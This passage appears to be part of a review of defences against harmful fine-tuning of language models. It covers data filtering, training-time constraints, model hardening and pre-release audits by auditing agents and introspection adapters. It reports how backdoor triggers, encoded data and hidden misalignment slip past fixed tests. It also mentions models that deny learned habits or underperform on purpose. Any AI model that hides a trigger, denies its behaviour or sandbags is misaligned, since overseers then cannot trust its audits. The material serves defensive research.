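| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5 | 78.5 | 56.5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |

DataShield did best in every row, but in five of the six its models were still far less safe than the original. The remaining 80% of the data evidently contained many samples that weaken refusals. The comparison has no control that removes a random 20% of samples, and it covers safety but not utility. On all three test sets, the results for Llama 3 on Dolly with He and colleagues' filter are identical to those for Qwen on unfiltered Dolly, which suggests a copying error.

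DataShield took half an hour to rank 10,000 samples, compared with 3.5 hours for He and colleagues' method and 40 hours for SEAL. At that speed, a provider could score every upload without waiting for a failed test.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a check that takes even less compute. It averages the model's internal states over a dataset, scales the average, and adds it to the model's internal state as the model answers test questions before fine-tuning. If unwanted behaviour appears, the provider has a warning before any training. But the method gives one prediction for the whole dataset, so it can't identify which samples to remove.

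### Gradients against a language-model judge

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison between judging texts and measuring their effects. It uses Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples, far larger than a typical customer's upload. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers used a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, computed gradients for only its last four blocks of layers, and compressed the results. Eight H100 GPUs processed the collection in about an hour.

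Reddy and colleagues scored each example by how closely its gradient matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, and removed the 20% that matched most closely. For comparison, they had a larger model, Qwen 3 8B, rate every example from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) on a detailed written scale, and removed the 20% rated most unsafe. They then trained several models on each version of the data and tested them with a standard automated attack. The table shows the attack's success rate in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

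| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge | He and colleagues | Gradient tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

Gradient tracing gave the lowest rate for every model, and performance on mathematics, programming and medical questions mostly stayed close to that of models trained on all the data. The headline 22% reduction is Qwen's relative fall from 47.7% to 37.0%, or about 11 percentage points. Against a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, the gains were only 3 to 7 points. For the 8B model, gradient tracing's lead over the judge in the table is only 1.7 points and could be chance.

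The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the judge. When Reddy and colleagues varied the share of data removed for Llama 3.2 1B, the judge did best at 10%, with an attack success rate of 35.0%, and gradient tracing did best at 20%, with 30.3%. Comparing each method at its best setting roughly halves the gap in the table, from 8.7 points to 4.7. The judge was also told to rate how unsuitable a text was for the public, including whether it contained mild swearing or financial advice without a disclaimer, not how likely it was to weaken refusals. A stronger model with better instructions might do better.

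Both methods worked less well when they removed 40% of the data, and the judge then did more harm than good. They had probably begun to discard examples that support safety. Even at 20%, gradient tracing removed 39% of the WildJailbreak subset, which includes refusals of harmful requests, and the judge removed 33%. Reddy and colleagues compared gradients only with unsafe answers. Work by He and colleagues suggests that also comparing them with refusals might have spared some of these examples, but their own method, which makes both comparisons, gave worse results here.

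The scores from the 0.6B model also helped when Reddy and colleagues trained much larger models and models from other families. Shen and colleagues had similarly found that a small model could choose data for a bigger one. Part of a sample's effect must therefore be common to many models, so a provider could do most of its scoring with a small model and use less compute.

It is harder to say what the damaging samples have in common. The judge removed about 15% of each of three mathematics subsets, while gradient tracing removed between 8% and 19%. Gradient tracing more often removed arithmetic word problems, simple programming tasks and examples containing error messages from failed programs. The damaging samples that He and colleagues had found were mostly lists and mathematics, while Zhang and colleagues found long answers to open-ended questions. Yet in Cao and colleagues' experiments,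 mathematics data left refusals mostly intact. A provider could not turn these findings into a reliable list of suspicious features, so it would have to keep measuring how samples affect a model.

Even scoring samples by their effect on the model can fail when the harm is far removed from the subject of the data. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients link the insecure code from Betley and colleagues' study to the broadly harmful answers it produces. In an already misaligned Mistral model, a random sample of insecure code scored higher than a random sample of secure code 86.5% of the time (chance is 50%). In a misaligned Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%. Before the models were misaligned, the figures were 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen, so scores computed from the original weights were almost useless for flagging the insecure code.

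If the first training run produced a misaligned model, a provider could compute the scores with that model. But for refusals, Hu and colleagues found that scoring worked with a safe model and not with a damaged one. The provider would therefore need scores from both a safe model and a misaligned one, and would have to notice the misalignment before it knew to compute the second set.

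## Limiting what the model learns during training

A filter such as GradShield may keep one sample and discard another even when their scores differ by less than the scoring error. A provider could instead train on both samples and let the doubtful one change the weights less.

Limiting what the model learns is most useful when only part of a sample is harmful. If a long support transcript contains nineteen good exchanges and one threat, removing the whole sample discards the good exchanges too. A false alarm also does less damage, because the model still learns something from a harmless sample that looked suspicious. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* points out that privacy rules or contracts may keep the provider from inspecting the customer's samples. Some of these methods help in that case because they never judge the samples. However, a careless customer gets no warning and may upload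 the same harmful material again.

A provider can either harden the base model beforehand or change the customer's training run. Hardening happens once and adds no overhead to later runs, but the provider has to choose the strength of the protection before seeing the data. Changing the run means modifying the loss or the weight given to each sample or token. This allows the defence to respond to the data, but adds some overhead to every job.

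### Protecting the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". This finding led to an early method that changes the training run.

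Harmful fine-tuning also changed these first tokens most. With 100 harmful examples, the chat model's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a loss that holds back learning at the start of an answer. It multiplies the normal update for each token by

2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

where p_old is the probability that the original model gives the token and p_new is the probability that the model in training gives it now. The two are equal at first, so the update is normal. As the token becomes more likely than it was originally, the update shrinks, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. The standard settings are 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its update is 48% of normal in the first position, 2% in the next four and 89% anywhere later.

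The idea behind this method is still relevant, since *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety training of current models as shallow. But *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) notes that defences of this kind often need hand-tuned settings. They also depend on harm beginning at the start of the answer, because the constraint is weak on later tokens. When An and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on conversation summaries containing harmful passages, the constraint lowered attack success only from 77.2% to 74.7%. A large β for every token would not solve this, because it would also make it harder for the model to learn the customer's task.

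### Comparing a safe and an unsafe model

An and colleagues propose Dual-Reference SFT (supervised fine-tuning), a method that depends on the token itself rather than its position. It uses two reference models with fixed weights. The safe one is the original model, and the unsafe one is a copy that the provider has deliberately trained on harmful examples. The two give similar probabilities to harmless text, but the unsafe model gives much higher probabilities to harmful answers.

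For each token in the customer's data, the training program computes a control value from the probabilities that the two references give it:

control = 1 − 4 × min(p_safe / (p_safe + p_unsafe), 0.5)

The value runs from −1, when the safe model finds the token at least as likely as the unsafe one does, to almost 1, when only the unsafe model finds it likely. The program then multiplies the normal update for that token by

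(1 − control) × s

where s depends on how far the model in training has moved from the two references. At the setting that An and colleagues chose, s stays very close to 0.5, so the multiplier is about (1 − control) / 2.

Suppose a dataset contains a cake recipe and a user's request for a letter to frighten a tenant, along with the letter. In the recipe, both reference models give the word "flour" a probability of 0.2, so the control value is −1 and the update is about its normal size. The letter opens with "Dear", which the unsafe model gives a probability of 0.1. The safe model gives it only 0.001 because it would usually begin with a refusal. The control value is then about 0.96, and the update falls to roughly 2% of its normal size.

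Smaller differences between the safe and unsafe models reduce the update much less. If the unsafe model assigns a token twice the probability that the safe model does, two-thirds of the update remains. Once "Dear" is in place, the safe model may also assign fairly high probability to the rest of the letter, so the difference becomes small again. This fits An and colleagues' observation that the suppression is strongest in the early tokens of harmful answers. The method probably works mainly by keeping the model from learning to start a harmful passage, wherever in the answer it begins.

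The method adds little computing time. Because the references never change, the program can compute their probabilities once, before training. This took 52 seconds for about 8,000 mathematics samples on four H200 GPUs, and training the unsafe model took about a minute.

An and colleagues compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning, the first-token constraint and Lisa. Lisa, a 2024 method, alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples while limiting how far the weights move. Every training sample in the main test combined a legitimate task with a harmful passage. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

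| Model and task | Ordinary | Lisa | First-token constraint | Dual-Reference SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 42.2 | 22.7 | 20.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 81.2 | 57.7 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, mathematics | 91.5 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 77.2 | 65.5 | 74.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, summaries | 83.3 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 40.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, summaries | 90.0 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 75.4 |

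Dual-Reference SFT did best in every row of the table, but it made only the oldest model safe, and only on mathematics. Any loss of utility was modest. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on mathematics changed by between −2.5 and +1.1 percentage points, and the score for summaries fell by 1.0 to 2.6 points. When only 1% of the samples contained harmful passages, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B was 16.3%, about half the rate without a defence.

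Dual-Reference SFT worked much better on openly harmful data. With one set of 100 harmful examples, attack success rates were 88% to 95% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.8% to 3.9% after Dual-Reference SFT. Its lead over the other methods depends partly on the training settings. Most of the tests did not use a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises over the first few steps. When An and colleagues added one for Llama-2, attack success fell from 60.9% to 17.8% with Lisa and from 25.2% to 6.1% with the first-token constraint, although their text describes these changes as increases. Dual-Reference SFT stayed at 2.1%.

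Dual-Reference SFT had mixed results on implicit harmful data. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless summaries alone led to attack success rates between 20.5% and 24.8%. Dual-Reference SFT reduced the rate to 2.1% for Llama-2 but only to about 14% for the other two models, perhaps because harmless text contains few tokens on which the references differ.

Dual-Reference SFT was also less effective against backdoors. When the trigger was present, attacks succeeded 71% to 91% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and still succeeded 20% to 49% of the time after Dual-Reference SFT. Without the trigger, every model complied with fewer than 2% of harmful requests.

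The method depends on the unsafe model, which An and colleagues usually trained on 2,500 harmful examples. Cutting that to 500 raised attack success on one test only from 14.3% to 15.1%, but cutting it to 250 raised it to 19.8%. The examples also need to be varied. If they leave out some kind of harm, the two reference models may give similar probabilities to it, and the customer's model will then learn it at close to the normal rate.

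### Changing attention

In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to change how the model processes harmful text. Language models contain many attention heads, components that set how much the model draws on each earlier token. Many heads put much of their attention on one token, called an attention sink, even though it carries little meaning. The sink is usually the first token. For each head, Liu and colleagues calculated a divergence, the average attention on the sink in harmful answers minus the average in refusals. A head that puts 0.55 on the sink in harmful answers and 0.40 in refusals has a divergence of 0.15.

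Heads with a positive divergence became slightly more common as the training data became more harmful. In models trained with Lisa, their number rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the data went from zero to half. Liu and colleagues also switched off heads of each kind and concluded that those with a positive divergence promote harmful answers. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result, apparently by mistake.

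Surgery adds a penalty to the loss on the customer's data:

loss + λ × (average over all heads of max(0, divergence))

A head with a divergence of 0.15 adds to the penalty, and one with a negative divergence adds nothing. The program measures divergence at each step using harmful answers and refusals from the provider's own collection, so it never needs to identify which of the customer's samples are harmful.

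In the main test, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 samples, 10% of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 27.6% of test requests, compared with 14.8% with Lisa and 8.9% with Surgery. Accuracy on mathematics was 68.5% with Surgery, slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. When all the training data were harmless, Surgery reduced harmful answers from 15.1% to 5.5%. A run took 0.24 hours with Surgery instead of 0.19.

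The results depend on the settings. When Liu and colleagues raised λ from 300 to 500 for Qwen2.5-14B, the share of harmful answers rose from 11.3% to 22.2%. With a tenth of the usual learning rate, Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests, but its accuracy on mathematics was 19.4%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary fine-tuning at the same rate. A provider that lets customers choose the learning rate would have to test the whole permitted range. The harmful samples in the simulated uploads came from the same collection as the provider's examples, which probably made the defence's task easier than it would be in practice.

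### Hardening the model beforehand

Vaccine and Booster, both first published in 2024, change a provider's safety training before release. Harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's internal states, so Vaccine deliberately shifts them in the direction that most disrupts refusals and trains the model to refuse anyway.

Booster works on the weights. At each step of safety training, it simulates a small update on harmful data and measures how much the loss on harmful answers falls. If the loss falls from 4.0 to 3.4, Booster adjusts the weights so that the same simulated update would achieve less than 0.6. It combines this aim with ordinary refusal training by using the gradient

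g_refusal + λ (g_harm − g′_harm)

where g_harm is the gradient on harmful data at the current weights, g′_harm is the same gradient after the simulated update, and λ sets the strength of the protection.

Antibody, the method that Nguyen and colleagues developed, hardens the model and also changes the training run. Its hardening step resembles Booster's but adjusts λ as it goes, adding protection only when refusal training does not provide enough by itself. It also trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update. During the customer's run, it scores each sample by how likely the model finds the customer's answer compared with a generic refusal:

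score = log [P(customer's answer) / P(refusal)]

weight = e^(score / τ) / (sum of e^(score / τ) over the batch)

The constant τ sets how strongly the weights respond to the scores. With τ = 1 and a batch of four samples that score 2, 2, 2 and −2, the first three get weights of 33% each and the last gets 0.6%. Since the weights add up to 100%, the method can only shift learning from some samples to others. The model would still learn at full strength from a batch of only harmful samples. Nguyen and colleagues tested datasets in which at most a quarter of the samples were harmful.

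The table shows the percentage of test requests that Llama-2-7B answered harmfully after training on four tasks, with 20% harmful samples in the data.

| Customer's task | Ordinary | Lisa | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 36.3 | 22.9 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| Topics of news articles | 34.6 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics | 23.9 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| Everyday instructions | 39.5 | 11.4 | 36.9 | 24.2 |

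Antibody was far ahead on the first three tasks, and its average utility was slightly higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning. On everyday instructions, though, the model gave twice as many harmful answers with Antibody as with Lisa. Everyday requests resemble harmful ones more than mathematics problems do, which may make them harder to separate from harmful requests. But that test also used 100 passes through the data instead of 20, and Nguyen and colleagues ran it only once.

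Both parts of the method helped reduce harmful answers. On mathematics, the Booster-like step alone reduced them from 23.9% to 13.0%. Weighting the samples brought them down to 4.4%, and training the model to refuse after a simulated update, to 1.2%.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combines Vaccine and Booster in a single hardening procedure. Each step of safety training then takes about four times as much computation, but the provider hardens the model only once. The study hardened Llama-2-7B in three ways, trained each version on 500 harmful samples and tested it with ten harmful requests. All three versions had refused every request before the harmful training. The table shows the results afterwards, including a content score from OpenAI's moderation service, where lower scores mean safer text.

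| Hardening method | Content score | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 0.411 | 3 of 10 |
| Booster | 0.401 | 5 of 10 |
| Both | 0.315 | 2 of 10 |

The combined method produced the safest content but the fewest refusals. This is possible because a model can give a vague or useless answer to a harmful request instead of refusing it. Such an answer may do little harm, but the difference matters to a provider because a refusal makes clear to the user, and to anyone monitoring the service, that the request was unacceptable.

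The evidence for this trade-off is weak. The difference between two and five refusals could easily be chance (p = 0.35), and a second run of the combined method produced four. The effect on content has somewhat better support, because the content score fell to 0.221 at the highest strength of the Vaccine component. The study has no unhardened model for comparison, so it cannot show how much any of the three methods helped. It also reports a keyword-based harm score but rightly disregards it, because a polite refusal can score higher than a dangerous answer.

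### Independent tests of hardening

Most of these methods outperformed the alternatives in their own developers' tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of *SafeTuneBed*, makes a broader comparison. It covers only hardening, so it does not test Dual-Reference SFT or Surgery. The researchers assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and can try many training settings, and they looked for the most harmful model that kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test. They rated each answer from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly it met a harmful request.

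Researchers applied nine attacks to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that others had hardened. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. In smaller experiments, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as vulnerable.

They then rebuilt seven hardening methods, checked each against its published results, and applied it to two versions of Llama-3-8B and to Qwen3-8B. In the table's last column, "little effect" means the average score under malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

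| Method | What it does | Check of the published effect | Full-strength attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Resists a simulated harmful update | Confirmed: score fell from 0.18 to 0.03 | Little effect |
| CRL | Groups the internal states for harmful requests together | Confirmed for hostile prompts: success fell from 15% to 5% | Little effect |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data as more predictable text | Confirmed: score fell from 0.58 to 0.37 | Llama stayed harmful and lost most of its general knowledge |
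| RSN-Tune | Trains only neurons linked to safety | Not reproduced | Little effect |
| SDD | Teaches irrelevant answers to harmful requests | Partly reproduced, with a learning rate 40 times higher | Little effect |
| T-Vaccine | Applies Vaccine to selected layers | Confirmed: 7% harmful answers, against a published 15% | Llama stayed harmful and lost most of its general knowledge |
| TAR | Resists a series of simulated harmful updates | Small effect: score fell from 0.76 to 0.72 | Score fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model of three |

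RSN-Tune was the only method for which Hossain and colleagues found no sign of the published benefit, even when they ran its original code. Most of the others worked under conditions close to those in the original papers but failed against stronger attacks. Two methods also made Llama nearly useless before any attack. For one of them, CTRL, ordinary training on the same data did similar damage, so the data or training settings may be the cause.

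A customer of a fine-tuning service has far less freedom than this attacker, because the provider sets the number of training steps and can filter the data first. Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned two methods to resist it. Booster then cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B but only to 0.41 on the base Llama-3-8B. A variant of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, the tuned versions still scored at least 0.82. Hardening may therefore usefully protect against a few harmful samples that a filter missed, but the benefit varies so much between models that a provider would have to measure it on its own model.

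## Checking the trained model before release and in use

Hardening protects some models well and others barely at all, so a provider has to test each fine-tuned model before releasing it. The usual test measures the attack success rate on a fixed set of harmful requests, such as HEx-PHI, which contains the 330 instructions from Qi and colleagues' experiments. This test works well when fine-tuning has weakened refusals in general, but it is much less useful for a model that gives harmful answers only under conditions the test doesn't include.

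### Why a fixed test can pass a compromised model

A model with a backdoor misbehaves only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be any condition a prompt meets, such as a rare string of characters, a topic or a kind of task. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies attacks in which the task itself is the trigger. For example, a model might insert a planted phrase whenever it writes a short poem.

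If a share q of all prompts meets the condition, a test of n random prompts includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at one in 10,000 and n = 330, that probability is about 3%. Even then, the provider might not notice one extra harmful answer, because sound models also give a few. A longer test would help only slightly. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that there are too many possible conditions for any fixed test to find such behaviour reliably.

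A fine-tuned model can behave much more harmfully when a trigger is present than under ordinary conditions. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 1,000 samples, 1% of them harmful. In one audit, the model answered 2.3% of the HEx-PHI requests harmfully under ordinary conditions and 51% when the test reproduced a condition from the harmful samples. The original model answered 5.3% harmfully under the same condition.

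Hidden conditions can also arise without anyone planning them. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment with as little as 5% insecure code in the training data, and further fine-tuning on harmless data did not remove it. A provider that follows a suspicious job with harmless training may therefore only hide the problem.

In all these cases the model learned the condition from the training data, so a provider that has the dataset can search it for likely conditions and include them in the test.

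### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues automated this search with an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a fine-tuning job over many steps. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 4, had access to the dataset and to the model before and after fine-tuning. It could use six tools in any order:

- view one training sample at a time
- request a summary of the whole dataset from a smaller model that read every sample
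- put the same question to both models and compare the answers
- run HEx-PHI on either model
- run a tailored version of HEx-PHI, changed to match conditions in the training data
- write and run short programs.

The agent ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10 and the evidence for it. A score of 0 to 2 meant the model still behaved safely throughout, and 9 or 10 meant severe failures in several areas. A provider would choose a threshold and withhold any model that scored at or above it.

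Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to reproduce eight kinds of harmful fine-tuning from earlier research. Two of the models were trained on encoded data, two on insecure code (one with a trigger), and one on number lists from a misaligned teacher model, as in subliminal learning. Checking training samples one at a time was of little use. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the eight datasets, and in the dataset with 1% harmful samples it flagged only harmless ones.

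For comparison, they trained five harmless models, one each on Alpaca, a similar public collection called HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, Kashmiri texts, and insecure code written for teaching.

The agent audited every model 20 times with each combination of tools, giving 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per combination. The table shows the detection rate in per cent at three false positive rates. The last column gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a random audit of a harmful model scores higher than a random audit of a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

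| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 | 0.761 |
| Model queries only | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.563 |
| Training data only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 | 0.849 |
| Data and queries | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 | 0.788 |
| Data, queries, standard benchmark | 1.9 | 35.6 | 58.8 | 0.849 |
| Data, queries, tailored benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 0.865 |
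| Data, queries, tailored benchmark, summary | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 | 0.811 |
| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 | 0.811 |

The main result is a 56.2% detection rate with all tools at a 1% false positive rate, using a threshold score of 9. That false positive rate represents one false alarm in 100 harmless audits. To exclude it, a provider would have to require a score of 10, which only ten of the 160 harmful audits received.

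The row above shows the same fragility in the opposite direction. Without the ability to run programs, the agent detected 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate, but at a 5% rate the two combinations performed almost equally. The gap at 1% is more likely to come from a few harmless audits that happened to score high when the agent couldn't run programs than from the programs making the agent thirteen times better.

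One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 0.03% to 5.4%. The uncertainty here is larger because these audits covered only five harmless datasets. The thresholds also come from the same audits as the detection rates, so a provider that fixed a threshold in advance might do worse.

The tailored benchmark made the most difference at strict thresholds. With no false positives allowed, replacing the standard benchmark with the tailored one raised detection from 1.9% to 45.3%. This is probably because a test that reproduces the right condition gives the agent strong evidence, so the harmful model scores well above the harmless ones. At a 5% false positive rate, the two benchmarks did about equally well.

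Adding tools didn't always help the agent, whose AUROC was higher with the training data alone than with all the tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing agents on 56 models with planted behaviours in *AuditBench*, and found that a tool can produce accurate clues that the agent then fails to use well.

### Pooling several audits

The scores varied between audits of the same model. To reduce this variation, Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit each job separately. Another agent then read their conclusions, investigated further and gave the final score. With only the training data and model queries, this approach detected 49.4% of the harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. At a 5% false positive rate the advantage was smaller, with 55.8% detected compared with 40.4% for the single agent.

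Pooling helps because one odd audit no longer decides the outcome. It can't correct a mistake that all ten agents make for the same reason, such as treating a harmless dataset as suspicious.

A single audit with these two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Pooling would raise the audit's cost to at least $10. That may be acceptable for a large job, but the audit can cost far more than the training it checks. Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training for under 20 cents.

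The detection rate also depends on which model is the auditor. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, Sonnet 4 detected 20.3% of harmful jobs and OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6%. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely raised false alarms but failed to bring out the harmful behaviour. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better auditors. Egler and colleagues avoided the larger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some material, so a provider may need an auditor without those restrictions.

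### Hard cases and false alarms

With all tools and a threshold of 9, the agent detected each kind of harmful fine-tuning in at least one of its 20 audits. It did worst on the model trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher. In one audit, this model answered 4.3% of the HEx-PHI requests harmfully, less than the original model's 5.3%. When the agent did flag it, this was often because the instructions in the number requests looked suspicious. Testing with similar instructions did bring out harmful answers, but the agent found no clue in the numbers themselves.

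The dataset with 1% harmful samples was hard because an agent that views 20 of the 1,000 samples at random has only an 18% chance of seeing any of the ten harmful ones. The summary tool solved this by covering every sample.

Encoded data was easier for the agent than one might expect. It often worked out the encoding from a few samples, used it to question both models, and found that only the fine-tuned one gave harmful answers. Egler and colleagues point out that models couldn't do this when researchers first described the attack in 2024.

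The model with a trigger in its insecure code received some of the highest scores, perhaps because Sonnet 4 had learned about such backdoors from published research. The agent may do worse on kinds of harmful fine-tuning that nobody has written about. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract it with misleading training samples, but they expect a more sophisticated customer might succeed.

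Several of the false alarms were responses to real problems in the models. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes tried to answer harmful requests in that language, although it mostly produced gibberish. The one trained on teaching examples wrote insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. The protein model stated doubtful links to diseases as facts, and in one audit it answered dangerous questions about proteins that the original model had refused. The agent also found that refusals were weaker after training on Alpaca, which is consistent with Cao and colleagues' results.

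The study counted all of these as false positives because the datasets were harmless, but a provider would want to know about some of them.

A capable agent can also find some way to make almost any model misbehave. Comparing the two models under the same condition helps to separate this from damage done by fine-tuning:

added harm = (harmful answers after fine-tuning) − (harmful answers before)

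The difference was about 46 percentage points for the model with 1% harmful samples under the triggering condition, and 2 points for one Alpaca model on the standard benchmark.

This comparison still requires judgment. In the published examples, the agent gave a score of 6 to the protein model, the teaching-code model and the number-list model. A threshold low enough to flag the number-list model would also have flagged the other two.

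### Searching without the training data

A provider may have to delete a customer's data before the audit, or may lack permission to inspect it. Sun and colleagues propose a method that needs only the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models. It compares the probabilities that each model gives to the next word on 141 kinds of task, and selects the three where the probabilities differ most. It then samples answers to those tasks and looks for phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the original's.

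Sun and colleagues tested the method on 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 ordinary samples and 10 to 50 planted ones. In 53 of these models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers to the target task. The method identified the right task for 45 of the 53 and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

The short list of tasks is essential. When Sun and colleagues searched all 141 tasks instead, they wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because harmless fine-tuning also teaches a model to favour certain phrases. But the list becomes unreliable when the fine-tuning job covers many tasks. In a smaller test of 12 models, the method identified the right task in eight when the harmless data covered 20 tasks, but in at most two when it covered 40 or 100.

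The method looks for repeated wording, so it is better suited to detecting planted advertising or propaganda than to detecting that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests. Harmful answers to different requests may have no unusual phrase in common.

### Asking a model what it has learned

An auditor could also ask the fine-tuned model whether it has any unusual habits. Models often answer such questions unreliably, and some have learned to deny their habits. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a set of added weights that makes a model describe its own behaviour:

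1. They fine-tuned nearly 600 copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each to show a known behaviour, such as playing down the risk of fire.
2. They trained a single LoRA adapter to make each copy describe its behaviour in answer to a general question.
3. They trained the adapter further to prefer accurate descriptions over invented ones.
4. They attached it to new fine-tuned models and asked the same kind of question.

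One test used nine models that had been trained on encoded data to comply with encoded harmful requests but behave normally otherwise. The adapter's training had included nothing similar. Another language model condensed the answers into five likely behaviours, and a run counted as a success if any of the five was right. The average success rate was 57.8%, and the method identified the behaviour at least once for seven of the nine models. It identified that the models complied with harmful requests but never that the requests had to be encoded, so a provider would still have to find the triggering condition.

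This result is close to Egler and colleagues' 56.2% but less impressive, because the adapter had five guesses per model and the test included no harmless models from which to measure a false positive rate. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the false positive rate is high, because the adapter tends to attribute behaviours from its own training to models that don't have them. In another test, the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that underperformed on purpose, and in 15.8% of answers from similar models that didn't.

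Adding harmless models to the adapter's training might reduce such false alarms, but it could also cause misses. In experiments without the third step, adding models with harmless roles cut correct reports of misaligned behaviour from 40.5% to 25.6%.

The adapter was more useful as one tool among several. On AuditBench, an agent using it identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool, though the agent could make ten guesses. The provider first has to train hundreds of models for each base model it offers, but after that, checking another job takes little compute.

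Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the adapter method on seven behaviours planted in Qwen3-14B. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% for some behaviours to zero for others. Where the share was near zero, over 95% of the reports described behaviours that the model didn't have.

One proposed method trains a new adapter for each job from the customer's own data. It averages the difference between the model's internal states on that data and on ordinary requests, then trains the adapter to keep this difference active while the model answers questions about itself. An extra loss term stops the model from acting out the behaviour when it should describe it. The method detected all seven behaviours and produced about half as many false reports.

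Someone reading the training data could have noticed most of those behaviours, such as adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. The adapter's reports also included broad misalignment that a reader would not have expected from the data alone. But the method would probably miss the kind of damage that Alpaca itself does to refusals, because the ordinary requests used for comparison come from a cleaned version of Alpaca.

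### Comparing internal states and weights

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, tried to detect harmful fine-tuning without generating any text. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts and subtracts one internal state from the other. Part of this difference comes from changes in style. To remove it, CANARY uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set. It deletes features linked to formatting and tone and computes

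score = ‖filtered (h_new − h_old)‖²

where h_old and h_new are the internal states before and after fine-tuning. If the filtered difference has components of 3 and 4, the score is 3² + 4² = 25. The provider averages the scores over the prompts and flags the model if the average is well above that of clean fine-tuned models.

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into the training data of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. CANARY detected the harmful training with an AUROC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the data was harmful, while a method that amplifies changes in the model's written answers found nothing until the share reached 7.5%. When the model was trained on a harmless legal persona or random tokens, CANARY's AUROC was about 0.5, which is chance level, so it wasn't just detecting that the model had changed.

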